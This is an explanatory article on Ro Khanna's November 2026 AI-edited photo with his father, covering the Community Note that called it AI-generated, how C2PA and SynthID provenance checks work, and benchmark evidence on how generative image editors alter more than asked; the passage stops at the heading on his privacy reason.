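# Ro Khanna's AI-edited family photo of November 2026

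## Who Ro Khanna is and what he posted on 28 November 2026

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from California, posted a picture on X of himself and his father watching a college football game at home. Viewers noticed strange details, including warped faces in the family photos on a shelf, and many concluded that Khanna had used artificial intelligence to make up the whole scene. A reader note under the post labelled the picture AI-generated. The next day Khanna said he had used AI only to blur family photos, for privacy. The original photo was real, as Novak reported in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (2026) for the technology site Gizmodo, but by then the claim that the scene was made up had already spread.

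### Khanna and the 2028 race

Khanna has represented California's 17th district, in Silicon Valley, in the House since 2017. According to The Daily Beast, he was the lead sponsor of the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which led to the release of millions of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he worked with Republican Thomas Massie on the issue. His office lists among his autumn work a bill for universal child care, a bill to create a commission to investigate what he calls abuses of power by the Trump administration, and a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about working with China on AI safety. He also wants tighter rules for AI in the United States, and complained at a Washington event that "we have no regulation" (Axios, *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI*, 2025).

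He also posts often, and not only about policy. Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley’s Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026) opens with Khanna posting during what should have been a December vacation. Between posts about the Epstein files and turning the utility PG&E into a customer-owned co-op, he told his followers that his favorite Christmas carol was "Joy to the World". A picture of football with Dad on Thanksgiving weekend was a similarly personal post.

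The post was also what people expect from a politician considering a run for president, as Khanna openly was. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Porter (2026) reported in *Dem Star's Allies Fire 2028 Starting Gun Days After Rout* that allies were urging him on. Their group, "Run Ro", is a draft committee, which promotes a candidate who has not yet declared. Its leaders are Jamaal Bowman, a former congressman from New York, and the progressive strategist Nomiki Konst, according to The Yeshiva World's *RUN RO*, which credits the news to NBC. The activist groups RootsAction and Progressive Democrats of America sponsor a separate campaign, Run Ro Run AOC (2026), to get Khanna, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, or both into the race.

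Khanna had told Politico earlier in November that he would decide "sometime over the holidays", as Hartley noted in *Dem Rep Clears Up AI Mystery in Photo With Dad* (2026). On Sunday 29 November, the day he explained the picture, he told NBC News that "of course" there would be room for him in the race if Ocasio-Cortez ran.

### Notes, editors and watermarks

X, formerly Twitter, lets people post short texts and pictures that others can reply to and share. Some posts have a Community Note below them. X users write these notes and rate one another's, and a note becomes visible when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Hartley describes the feature as a way to flag posts that lack context or could mislead. The post stays up, and the note is not a ruling by the company that the post is false.

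An AI image editor is a generative model that takes a picture and a written request and returns a new picture with the change made. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have one built in, so a person who wants to hide a face can upload a photo, type a sentence and download the result. The model draws a new picture and may alter things the user didn't ask it to change. The blur brush in an ordinary photo program changes only the pixels under it, though using the two feels much the same. Novak observes that people increasingly turn to chatbots for small retouching jobs they would once have done with older tools.

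The same kind of model can also make a picture from words alone. Someone can ask for a congressman and his father on a couch and get a convincing image, even if neither man ever sat there. Such a picture is AI-generated because the model invented the scene instead of starting from a photograph of it. An AI-edited photo starts as a photograph of a real scene, which someone then changes with an AI image editor. The distinction can blur, since a long series of edits may leave little of the original photograph, but most cases are clearly one or the other.

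People say "it's AI" about both AI-generated and AI-edited photos, but the difference mattered a good deal for Khanna. An AI-generated picture would mean he had made up an afternoon with his father and presented it to the public as real. If the photo was only AI-edited, the afternoon had happened, and the remaining complaint was about retouching he had not mentioned.

The distinction is also hard to make with software, because the most reliable checks look for invisible watermarks. These are patterns that a tool adds to a picture's pixels, too faint to see but readable by matching software. Google created one, called SynthID, in 2023. Novak writes that in September 2026 Google opened a website where anybody can upload a picture and check it for watermarks from Google's or OpenAI's tools.

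A watermark check can be much better than a guess from appearances. In *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, Novak (2026) tested circulating pictures that purported to show President Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. ZeroGPT, a detector that ranks high in Google searches, rated the image "93% real", but Google's site found an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. The watermark is evidence that a tool produced the file, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. Novak warns that someone who asks a chatbot for one small correction may get back a picture with the watermark across all of it, just like a picture generated from scratch.

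### The post

Khanna posted the photo on X at 1:24 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday. That time is calculated from the long number at the end of the post's address, in which X encodes when a post was made. Marsden links to the post in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*. "Watching the Michigan-Ohio State game with my Dad, a huge Wolverines fan," Khanna wrote, referring to Michigan's team. He added that his father "never misses a game" and ended the caption with "Tough start."

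The picture Khanna posted that Saturday shows the two men side by side on a living room couch, with the game on a television. Framed family photos stand on a bookshelf, and one wall has a vent. The caption did not mention any editing.

Michigan and Ohio State meet every year in one of the best-known rivalries in college football, and Ohio State hosted the 2026 game. Ohio State led 21–0 at halftime, according to *Ohio State gains sense of redemption with 45-0 shutout of rival Michigan* (2026), a report on a site for the team's fans, and won 45–0. It was Michigan's third-worst loss ever and its worst since 1889, according to *No. 25 Ohio State routs Michigan 45-0* (Reedy and Herndon, 2026), an Associated Press report published at 4:38 p.m. Eastern, a little over three hours after Khanna's post. "Tough start" therefore fits what someone watching at 1:24 would have seen. It would be weak evidence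 that Khanna was on that couch, since anyone following the score could have written the same.

The post had nearly two million views by Sunday morning, according to VoteWiser's *Far-Left Rep. Ro Khanna Shares a Wholesome Family Moment*, a repost of an article from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site hostile to Khanna. That figure is best treated as approximate. X can count the same person more than once, so two million views means fewer than two million people. Many of the views probably resulted from people sharing the post to mock what was wrong with it.

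### What viewers found odd

The family photos drew the most attention. TMZ's *Rep. Ro Khanna Admits to Editing Family Photo With A.I* (2026) called the pictures on the bookshelf "seriously distorted", and Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026) listed them among the first things viewers noticed. Smith's *Ro Khanna Mocked Over AI-Altered Family Photo* (2026), on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, described the faces as warped rather than simply blurred. They still had features, but in the wrong shapes, which made them more unsettling than an ordinary blur.

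TMZ read the text on the television as "FOX MID NDON" where the name of the broadcast should have been. The letters were probably a mangled version of "Big Noon", Fox's brand for its midday Saturday college game. Some viewers also thought the play on the screen looked wrong. Smith describes Michigan players scattered deep in the end zone, the painted strip at the end of the field, with some seeming to melt into the lettering on the grass. Smith links this point to a New York Post article from the same day.

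X users pointed to five vents, by TMZ's count, in a piece of wall that looked only inches thick, and questioned where the air would come from. Complaints about the faces and lettering concerned small details where image models have most often made mistakes. The objection to the vents relied instead on a belief about how people build houses, and a genuine photograph of an odd house would give the same impression. Khanna specifically addressed the vents when he defended the picture.

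Few viewers seem to have distinguished between these things. Someone who has already seen a melted face and a nonsense word in a picture will suspect everything else in it, and will take a strange vent as further proof.

### The first reactions

Much of the ridicule that news outlets later quoted came overnight. Hartley collected three examples for The Daily Beast. The account @deedydas asked, "Why would you ai generate a picture of yourself watching football with your dad," in a post whose number dates it to about 11:16 p.m. Eastern on Saturday, nearly ten hours after Khanna's. At about 2:07 on Sunday morning, @pudgenet asked "why did you fake a picture of you and your dad watching a game?" and called it "incredibly weird." A third user called it "peak comedy" to generate an image meant to show that "you're just a totally normal guy". Hartley's link for that remark leads to Khanna's own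 post, so its author is unidentified.

All three thought the scene was invented. None asked whether the image was based on a real photograph, and the two who asked why wanted to know the motive for faking the afternoon. The "totally normal guy" joke also depends on who was posting. Few people would suspect an ordinary son of staging a football game with his father, but a likely presidential candidate has a reason to look ordinary, and voters have seen plenty of politicians try. The Community Note also led readers to think the scene was invented, since it labeled the image "AI-generated" and cited OpenAI as the authority.

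Partisan sites picked up the story within a day. VoteWiser reposted an article from The Gateway Pundit whose headline describes a wholesome family moment and then adds "Except It is AI Generated". The article says the picture "purports to show" Khanna beside his father. It relies on only two posts, both traceable: Khanna's own, embedded with its caption, and one by a user called Lunar Surfer, who attached an image and wrote "What is going on here Ro". Smith embedded the same post by Khanna but published on Sunday afternoon, after Khanna had replied, and used the word "altered" in the headline. Smith therefore made a different charge, that Khanna had warned about the dangers of AI three days before using it on a family picture.

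Other outlets that wrote after the reply made a similar adjustment. Hartley's article was harsh. It ran under the tag "Slop Secret" ("slop" is a common insult for careless AI output) and reported that Khanna had "fessed up" to doctoring a photo. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Rep. Ro Khanna admits using AI to edit family photo*, used the plainer word "edit".

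## The Community Note and what OpenAI's verification tool detects

The Community Note under Khanna's post read: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Marsden quoted it on Sunday 29 November. According to Novak, the note was still there, unchanged, on Monday evening. By then Khanna's explanation had been public for more than a day.

The note was based on a check that X users ran on the posted picture. They uploaded it to a public web page run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which looks for traces of OpenAI's tools, and to SynthID.com, Google's similar site. Novak reports that the picture was flagged as AI. That flag is weaker support for the word "AI-generated", which many readers took to mean that nobody had ever photographed the scene.

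### How a note gets onto a post

Any X user who meets certain activity requirements can write and rate notes as a contributor. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the feature, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A proposed note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". If opposing raters reach the required agreement, which in practice takes at least ten ratings, the status changes to "Currently Rated Helpful" and X shows the note to everyone. Among notes by human writers that have ten ratings or a final verdict, about one in ten reaches helpful status.

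X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025, and one built by Miller's team wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. People still do all the rating. Neither Marsden nor Novak says who or what wrote the note about Khanna.

A plain vote count would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X instead fits a statistical model to the ratings. It codes "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

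predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains the terms. The constant μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(u) is the individual rater's leniency. The values f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. The model estimates these positions from the ratings alone, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, so people who rate the same notes the same way end up close together. The product of the two positions is positive and raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side, and it is negative and lowers the rating when they are on opposite sides.

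The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness score, which measures how much raters like the note beyond what their leniency and opinions would explain. X shows a note when this score is high enough. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put the cut-off at 0.4 in October 2025. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes other filters in the live system, including one that holds back notes that lie too far to one side of the line.

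For example, suppose μ is 0.2 and two raters of average leniency, Ann at position +1 and Bob at −1, both rate a note "Helpful". To fit both ratings, 0.2 + i(n) + f(n) must equal 1 for Ann and 0.2 + i(n) − f(n) must equal 1 for Bob. The solution is f(n) = 0 and i(n) = 0.8, which is well above the cut-off.

Suppose Ann rates another note "Helpful" and Bob rates it "Not Helpful". The right-hand side of Bob's equation becomes 0, which gives f(n) = 0.5 and i(n) = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. If nine more people with Ann's position also rate it "Helpful", its average rating rises from 0.5 to 0.91, but i(n) is still 0.3 because, in the model, their shared opinion accounts for their approval.

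The real system estimates all these numbers together from millions of ratings. It penalises large values, and penalises a large i(n) more heavily than a large f(n). It therefore attributes ratings to raters' opinions where it can, and gives a note a high score only for approval that those opinions can't explain.

Under this rule, X displays notes about AI more often than average. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from X's public data as of 14 June 2026. X had displayed 21.7% of the notes on AI and technology, compared with 10.85% of all notes, and the AI notes divided raters less along political lines. The researchers sorted notes by keyword, so a note that mentions OpenAI would probably belong to this group.

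They also found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions and which X's model leaves out. Among heavily rated notes that hardly split people politically, the share shown fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along this second line grew. A note that relies on a company's "official" tool might well provoke that kind of distrust, though evidently not enough to keep this one hidden.

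Contributors of different politics could agree on the Khanna note because an admirer and an opponent could each upload the picture and get the same result. But the formula corrects only for opposing opinions. If both people misunderstand the result in the same way, the formula scores the mistaken note as it would a good one.

### How reliable displayed notes are

Community Notes have a good record, as far as researchers have checked. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But note writers can cite a large medical literature on vaccines, so the figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of notes about where a picture came from. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chuai's team, which found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds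 that the author would delete the post.

X keeps recalculating the score as new ratings arrive, so a note can also disappear. Chuai and colleagues analyzed 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status.

To find out why, the researchers compared ratings in 15-minute intervals before and after a note first appeared, and sorted raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's writer. Notes received many more ratings once they were displayed. Raters who usually agreed with the writer became more favorable, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. The researchers' simulations suggest that the hostile ratings account for a good part of the disappearances.

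Notes were more likely to disappear from posts that were political or came from influential or left-leaning accounts. Khanna is a prominent Democrat, so the findings about influential and left-leaning accounts fit his post, though it was about football, not politics. The note still lasted at least until Monday evening. The study found averages in data more than two years old, so its results can't be used to predict what will happen to a single note. They do show that contributors could have removed this one if enough of them had come to think it was wrong.

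### The signed record: C2PA metadata

OpenAI's verification tool looks for two provenance signals, pieces of information in a file that show which tool produced it. One is C2PA metadata, a signed record stored with the picture, which many products label "Content Credentials". C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. OpenAI began attaching these records to its images in 2024. Camera makers and news organizations are adopting the same standard for ordinary photographs, according to an OpenAI help page, so a C2PA record alone doesn't indicate that AI was used.

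The record includes the tool that made the file, the time, and actions like creating or editing. The software that writes the record also computes a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture even slightly. It adds the hash to the record, then signs the record with a key that only the issuer has.

To check a picture, the software computes a new hash from it and compares that with the hash in the record. It then tests the signature with the issuer's public key, which anyone may have and which works only on signatures made with the matching secret key. A certificate links the public key to a named company. If the hashes differ or the signature fails, someone has changed the picture or the record since the signing.

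OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, lists four possible results for the record: "trusted", "valid", "invalid" and "not present". Under the C2PA standard, "valid" means that the record passed the checks, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on a recognized list. OpenAI's tool reports a detection only if the record is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation action.

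C2PA metadata can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture data, not in the pixels. Social networks commonly make their own compressed copy of an uploaded picture, which may not include the metadata. A screenshot is a new file and would not normally contain the original's metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format among the things that can remove or break the metadata. A picture without it could therefore have come from any source.

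### The watermark: SynthID

SynthID, the invisible watermark from Google's AI lab DeepMind, is in the pixels themselves. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks it uses. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy that looks the same to a person but has slightly different pixel values. The decoder takes any picture and scores how likely it is to contain the watermark. If the score is above a fixed cut-off, the software reports a watermark.

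Training adjusts both networks to suit each other. In simplified form, it minimizes the average of

loss(g(t(f(x))), yes) + loss(g(t(x)), no), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and t is a random change to the picture, such as cropping or compression. The "yes" term penalises the networks when the decoder misses a watermark, and the "no" term penalises false alarms on unmarked pictures. The condition at the end limits d, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, to a small amount ε. A larger ε would allow a sturdier watermark, but people might start to see it.

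The watermark can survive resizing because, during training, the decoder almost always receives a randomly altered copy of the encoder's output. This favors patterns that are still readable in a smaller or rougher copy. The watermark can also survive a screenshot, which copies the pattern along with the rest of the picture but not the C2PA metadata stored in the original file.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to outside partners on 10,000 pictures, using 30 kinds of everyday change, including rotations, photo filters and overlaid text. They set the cut-off so that the decoder would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand. It found 99.98% of the watermarks when the changes varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest. The best competing method found 90.62% and 83.37% in the same two tests.

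Google ran these tests on its own product. The paper came out seven months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so it can't show which version OpenAI uses. Still, if OpenAI's error rates are anywhere near these, the flag on Khanna's picture is unlikely to be a false alarm, and Khanna confirmed that he had used AI.

For the note, the source of the test pictures matters more than the percentages. They came from ImageNet, a research collection made up largely of ordinary photographs. The encoder watermarked them without difficulty because its design doesn't require an AI-generated scene. Google's engineers chose to add the watermark to the finished picture so that one system would work with any image model. The encoder receives the complete frame, so a small edit to a photograph can result in a watermark across the whole picture.

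SynthID can also carry a short hidden message, 136 bits long in the version that Gowal and colleagues tested. They describe using the message to tell apart the models and customers that share the watermark, but don't describe using it to record how much of a picture a model changed.

Watermark Anything, a Meta system that was among the competitors in the test, can mark individual areas of a picture. In principle, such a mark could show that only the family photos on a shelf had changed, provided the editor left everything else alone.

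Gowal and colleagues distinguish establishing a file's origin from detecting AI-generated content, and complain that public discussion tends to focus on detection.

### What a check reports

OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. The Next Web said this was the first time a major Google rival had put SynthID in its own output. OpenAI said it would also keep C2PA metadata, so that each signal could make up for the other's weakness. On the same day it opened a preview of the verification tool. In July it extended the checks to audio and let outside developers build them into their software.

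Novak writes that ordinary users had been able to check pictures for SynthID since 2025, before Google opened SynthID.com in September. Unlike that site, OpenAI's page checks only for OpenAI's signals, so it can fail to flag a picture from another company's model.

The developers' version of OpenAI's tool gives separate results, "detected" or "not detected", for C2PA metadata and for the SynthID watermark. The C2PA result may also include the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The SynthID result can leave the model and time blank, in which case it shows only that the watermark is present. Neither result includes the user's request, how much of the picture changed, or whether the user started from a photograph.

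A negative result is even less informative, because the file may have lost its signals or may come from an older OpenAI model that never added them. OpenAI tells developers not to treat "not detected" as proof that a person made the content.

Novak doesn't say which signal people found in Khanna's picture, but SynthID is more likely. People were presumably checking copies saved from X, which may well have lost any C2PA record. Novak's account also suggests that SynthID.com, which looks for watermarks, flagged the picture. If so, the surviving signal was the less informative of the two, because a C2PA record can include edits as well as origin. An intact record might have told viewers more about how the file was made.

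### Where the note went beyond the check

In its guide for developers, OpenAI tells them to treat a detection as evidence of a specific signal, "not a complete history of a file". According to its help page, a detection means that content was "generated by, or exported from" OpenAI's tools, but does not confirm that the content is accurate or unedited. "Exported" also covers a photograph that someone uploads to ChatGPT, changes and downloads again. In a training video for journalists, OpenAI describes the tool as one helpful signal and says that final verification still comes from reporting.

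Professional fact-checkers have used it in that way. When people questioned a photo that Senator Mitch McConnell had released, PolitiFact ran it through OpenAI's and Google's tools, and neither found a signal. PolitiFact also consulted specialists in image forensics, including Hany Farid, who said his team had examined the faces, lighting and shading and found no evidence of AI generation. A negative result needs that kind of support more than a positive one does, but the Khanna note relied only on the tool.

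OpenAI's announcement says the tool helps answer the question "Was this generated with AI?" and shows an example result confirming that a picture "was generated with OpenAI tools". Anyone who uploaded Khanna's picture and saw a similar message could have written the note in good faith.

An AI image editor returns a new picture, so in a sense a model did generate the file Khanna posted, and the note can be defended as literally true. But people on X didn't understand "generated" that way, and nothing in the note suggested that the picture might be based on a real photograph.

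The tool established that OpenAI's software had produced the file. It could not establish that the scene was invented, because it flags edited photographs as well as images generated entirely from a text prompt. The word "confirmed" in the note therefore implied that OpenAI had verified a conclusion its tool cannot support. The note could have read "OpenAI's tool indicates that this image was made or edited with OpenAI software", which is hardly any longer and would not have become misleading after Khanna's explanation.

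## Khanna's explanation and how AI editing redraws a photo

Khanna answered his critics twice on the morning of Sunday 29 November. Judging by the number in its web address, the first reply went up at about 7:57 a.m. Eastern, roughly eighteen and a half hours after the original post. "Yes, we used AI to blur out one of the family pictures for privacy!" he wrote. Marsden reports that Khanna also said in his defense that he and his father had watched most of the game together, and that his father had thought about turning off the television at halftime.

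According to TMZ, people quickly pointed out that other parts of the picture looked altered too. At about 9:34, roughly 97 minutes after his first reply, Khanna wrote, "I used AI to blur some family photos and protect privacy on social media." This time he attached the second picture, which has white boxes over the family photos, and added that the vent really does look like that.

In his second reply, Khanna used "I" instead of "we" and "some family photos" instead of "one of the family pictures". "We" could include an aide or a relative who did the editing, or it could just be how a politician talks. Khanna named nobody else in either reply.

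The number of altered photos is easier to check. Novak found that two of the framed photos had become too distorted to recognize the people in them, and that a third had apparently vanished, so the number in Khanna's first reply was too low. Perhaps he asked the software to hide one photo, it altered three, and he described his request first and the result later. He may also have answered in a hurry. Either way, "blur" understates the change, since blurring a photo doesn't normally make it disappear.

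### The missing details

Khanna did not give the wording of his request or name the tool, and Novak calls the prompt unclear. The check described in the previous section points to OpenAI's software, so Khanna may have used ChatGPT or another company's app that sends pictures to OpenAI's models.

The model is unknown too. In September 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* listed two current models, gpt-image-2.5 Sunburst for work "where editing precision matters most" and Flare for fast everyday images. An older model could also have produced the posted picture if the app Khanna used still relied on one.

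Even the exact request would not fully explain the result. When a developer builds image editing into a conversation, a language model rewrites the user's message before passing it to the image model, which OpenAI says improves the results. A request like "blur the photos on the shelf" might reach the image model as a longer description of a living room with two men watching football. By default, the language model also decides whether to edit the existing picture or generate a new one. ChatGPT may work similarly, though OpenAI's guide describes the tools for developers.

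### Why a small request can change the whole picture

An ordinary blur replaces each pixel in the selected area with the average of that pixel and those around it. For example, if five pixels in a row have brightness 40, 40, 200, 40 and 40, where 0 is black and 255 is white, and the user selects the middle three, averaging each of those with its immediate neighbors changes the row to 40, 93, 93, 93, 40. The bright spot becomes dimmer and wider. The program doesn't change the two end pixels because they are outside the selection, and it wouldn't change a television on the other side of the room for the same reason.

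A generative editor works differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, describe the design of two openly available editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The software divides the photo into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a token. It also converts the written request into tokens.
2. It creates another set of tokens for the output picture, as many as the photo has, and fills them with random noise.
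3. The model adjusts the noisy tokens repeatedly until they describe a finished picture. The photo and the request stay fixed as references.
4. The software converts the finished tokens back into pixels.

The third step follows an equation:

dZ_out/dt = v(Z_text, Z_out(t), Z_photo, t)

Z_out stands for the tokens of the output picture, Z_text for those of the request and Z_photo for those of the original photo. t measures progress from noise to finished picture. The function v, which the model learned in training, gives the direction and speed of each output token's next change.

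The output starts as noise everywhere, including the parts nobody asked to change, so the model has to reconstruct the couch, the wall and the television from the reference photo. A good model's copy can look identical at a glance, but any part of it can come out wrong.

The parts also influence one another. At each step the model updates each token using attention, a weighted average over all the tokens from the request, the photo and the unfinished output. This lets the model match a new object to the lighting in the room, for example. It also means that a request about a shelf can affect what appears on the television, because nothing in the equation limits the change to the shelf.

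He and colleagues blame this lack of a limit for what they call over-editing. In one example, Qwen-Image-Edit made a requested addition but also changed the tone of a person's portrait. In another, it removed an object but also moved an elephant. The researchers then estimated which tokens belonged to the requested edit and tied the others to the original photo. This helped both models preserve the rest of the picture without retraining, which is good evidence for the explanation.

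OpenAI's models are closed, so their internal design may differ from the one He and colleagues studied. OpenAI's advice on masks nevertheless suggests a similar problem. A mask is a second image that marks the area to change. In traditional photo software it works like a stencil, which can be written as

final pixel = m × edited pixel + (1 − m) × original pixel

where m is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it. Outside the area the edited pixel drops out of the formula and the original comes through intact.

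With OpenAI's models, a mask is only part of the instructions. OpenAI warns that masking is "entirely prompt-based" and that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. In its example, a mask covers part of the water in a photo of an indoor pool. The prompt describes the whole finished scene, a sunlit lounge with a pool containing a flamingo, rather than just the flamingo to be added.

An app could still apply the stencil formula after the model returns its picture, if the two versions line up. The garbled lettering on Khanna's television suggests that his tool didn't do this.

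### Why faces and lettering suffer most

The faces in the framed photos and the letters on the television were small, which made them hard to copy. A typical phone photo measures 4032 by 3024 pixels, about 12 million in all. OpenAI's current models return at most about 8.3 million pixels. The landscape size OpenAI recommends, 1536 by 1024, has about 1.6 million, roughly an eighth as many as the phone photo.

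Suppose a face in a framed photo was 60 pixels wide when Khanna took the picture. At the recommended size, it would be about 23 pixels wide. In open models like the ones He and colleagues studied, a token typically covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the face would fit into about four tokens. The model would have little detail to copy and would fill in the rest with whatever its training makes likely. The father's face was much larger, so it would have given the model far more detail to copy.

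Lettering poses an additional problem because a small error can turn a letter into a different one or into a shape that isn't a letter, while a slightly wrong patch of wallpaper still looks like wallpaper. OpenAI says its models have improved significantly at text but "can still struggle with precise text placement and clarity".

The watermark covers the whole frame because the model redraws the whole picture. To mark only the edited part, the software would need that part's boundary, which a model that redraws everything doesn't supply.

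### Measuring unwanted change

Researchers often measure this kind of damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log10(255² / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the old and new values of every pixel outside the edit. The number 255 is the largest value a pixel can have in an ordinary picture. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a more faithful copy. If nothing outside the edit changed, the error would be zero and the score infinite.

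*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested 900 edits, mainly to see whether they were physically realistic, for example whether removing an object also removed its shadow. The researchers also masked out the area of each edit and used PSNR to measure how much the rest of the picture had changed.

With plain commands, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 15.48 dB. To convert that into an error, divide 255², which is 65,025, by 10 to the power of 1.548, which is about 35.3. The result is a mean squared error of about 1,840, and its square root is 43. A typical pixel that should have stayed the same was therefore off by about 43 levels out of 255. The same calculation gives these errors for two later models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro:

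| Model | All edits | Edits that test shadows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 15.48 dB (43 levels) | 16.82 dB (37 levels) |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 21.73 dB (21 levels) | 23.54 dB (17 levels) |
| Nano Banana Pro | 22.97 dB (18 levels) | 27.40 dB (11 levels) |

The averages for all edits understate how well the models would do on a request like Khanna's, because some of the test edits change the whole scene, such as turning day into night, and should alter almost every pixel. Nano Banana Pro scored only 11.30 dB on those edits. The shadow column is a fairer guide to local edits, although a correct shadow can also fall outside the masked area.

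The conversion into levels is also approximate. The published formula appears to add up the squared errors for red, green and blue. If the researchers' software also adds them up instead of averaging them, GPT-Image-1's typical error is about 25 levels per color, not 43, but the ranking of the models would stay the same.

More detailed instructions made the copies less faithful. When Pu and colleagues added a short physical explanation to each command, GPT-Image-1 fell to 15.22 dB (44 levels) and Nano Banana Pro to 22.55 dB (19 levels). GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 21.73 to 20.37 dB, and to 19.62 dB when the instructions also described the expected result. The edits themselves became more realistic. The loss of fidelity may matter for chatbots that automatically expand a user's request, though the added text in this test described physical effects, which encouraged the models to change more.

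PSNR also exaggerates changes that people hardly notice. If an editor made every pixel in a room 20 levels brighter, the score would be 22.1 dB, close to Nano Banana Pro's average, but most viewers would see the same room in slightly better light. Moving the picture sideways by a pixel or two can also lower the score considerably.

PSNR can also be high when a small but noticeable part of a picture is wrong, and this problem is more relevant to Khanna's photo. Suppose an editor copied everything perfectly except the lettering on a television, which took up a thousandth of the picture and was off by 100 levels. The mean squared error would be only 10. The PSNR would be about 38 dB, which is far above any score in the table and indicates an excellent copy, even though people on X would still have laughed at the lettering, "FOX MID NDON".

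### How well newer models leave things alone

GPT-Image-1 dates from 2025 and is now several versions old. In tests published in 2026, newer models preserved pictures better but still changed things they shouldn't have.

The most detailed figures come from Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*. They generated 1,920 simple scenes of colored shapes and asked 11 models to make edits with exactly one right answer, such as deleting a triangle or moving it 50 pixels. A program could then compare each result with the answer pixel by pixel. For each problem it calculated

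score = correctly edited pixels / (correctly edited + incorrectly edited + wrongly changed pixels)

The last term counts pixels that should have stayed the same, so a model can make the requested edit exactly and still score low if it alters the background. The researchers averaged the scores over a range of strictness, from exact color matches to fairly loose ones.

Google's Nano Banana 2 scored highest at 17.1%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 16.3%. Both did much better at removing objects, where GPT-Image-2 reached 50.6%. This may make it a little less surprising that one of Khanna's family photos disappeared, but the test doesn't show that models delete things when someone asks for a blur.

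Xu and colleagues also compared the area each model changed with the area it needed to change. For large edits, covering about 6% of the picture or more, the models typically changed between one and eight times the necessary area. For the smallest edits, covering less than about 0.1% of the picture, they changed between 50 and 1,400 times the necessary area. In a picture of about a million pixels, an edit that small covers at most 1,024 pixels, so a model that changes 1,000 times the necessary area alters nearly the whole picture.

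A framed photo on a shelf would probably fall between those extremes, but a living room has other features that made the test harder. GPT-Image-2's score dropped by 8.8 percentage points when the background was striped instead of plain, and by 11.3 points when the scene contained the most objects.

These results need some caution, because flat shapes on plain backgrounds make tiny color errors easy to count. The researchers counted a pixel as changed if its color shifted by more than a modest amount, a difference a person might notice in a flat area of color but would probably miss in a photograph. Most edits to a photo also have no single right answer. The test is good evidence that models redraw more than they need to, but weaker evidence of how bad the result would look.

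On real images, OpenAI's models compare well with others. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026) tested edits to images taken from above and found that GPT and Gemini preserved roads, trees and surrounding buildings relatively well. Grok did worst, and often reconstructed the whole image. In *MIEScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), fifteen people rated each of 36,000 pictures that models had made by combining two or more source images. GPT-Image-2 came first of 12 models in every category, including how well it preserved the people and objects in the sources. But the models were generally weak at replacing text, because they had trouble reconstructing the details of the lettering.

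*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,200 editing requests based on what people ask for online. The researchers conclude that current models still have trouble telling what a request covers and what they should leave alone. Judging this automatically is also difficult. The researchers built a program to decide which of two edits better preserved the original, and it agreed with human experts about 82% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

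These tests used GPT-Image-2, but by September 2026 OpenAI was recommending a newer model, gpt-image-2.5, so Khanna's tool may have done better than the tests suggest. His picture still looks like a typical result. The edit preserved the two men and the room well enough for him to post it, and the worst damage was to small faces and small text.

### Whether the privacy reason makes sense

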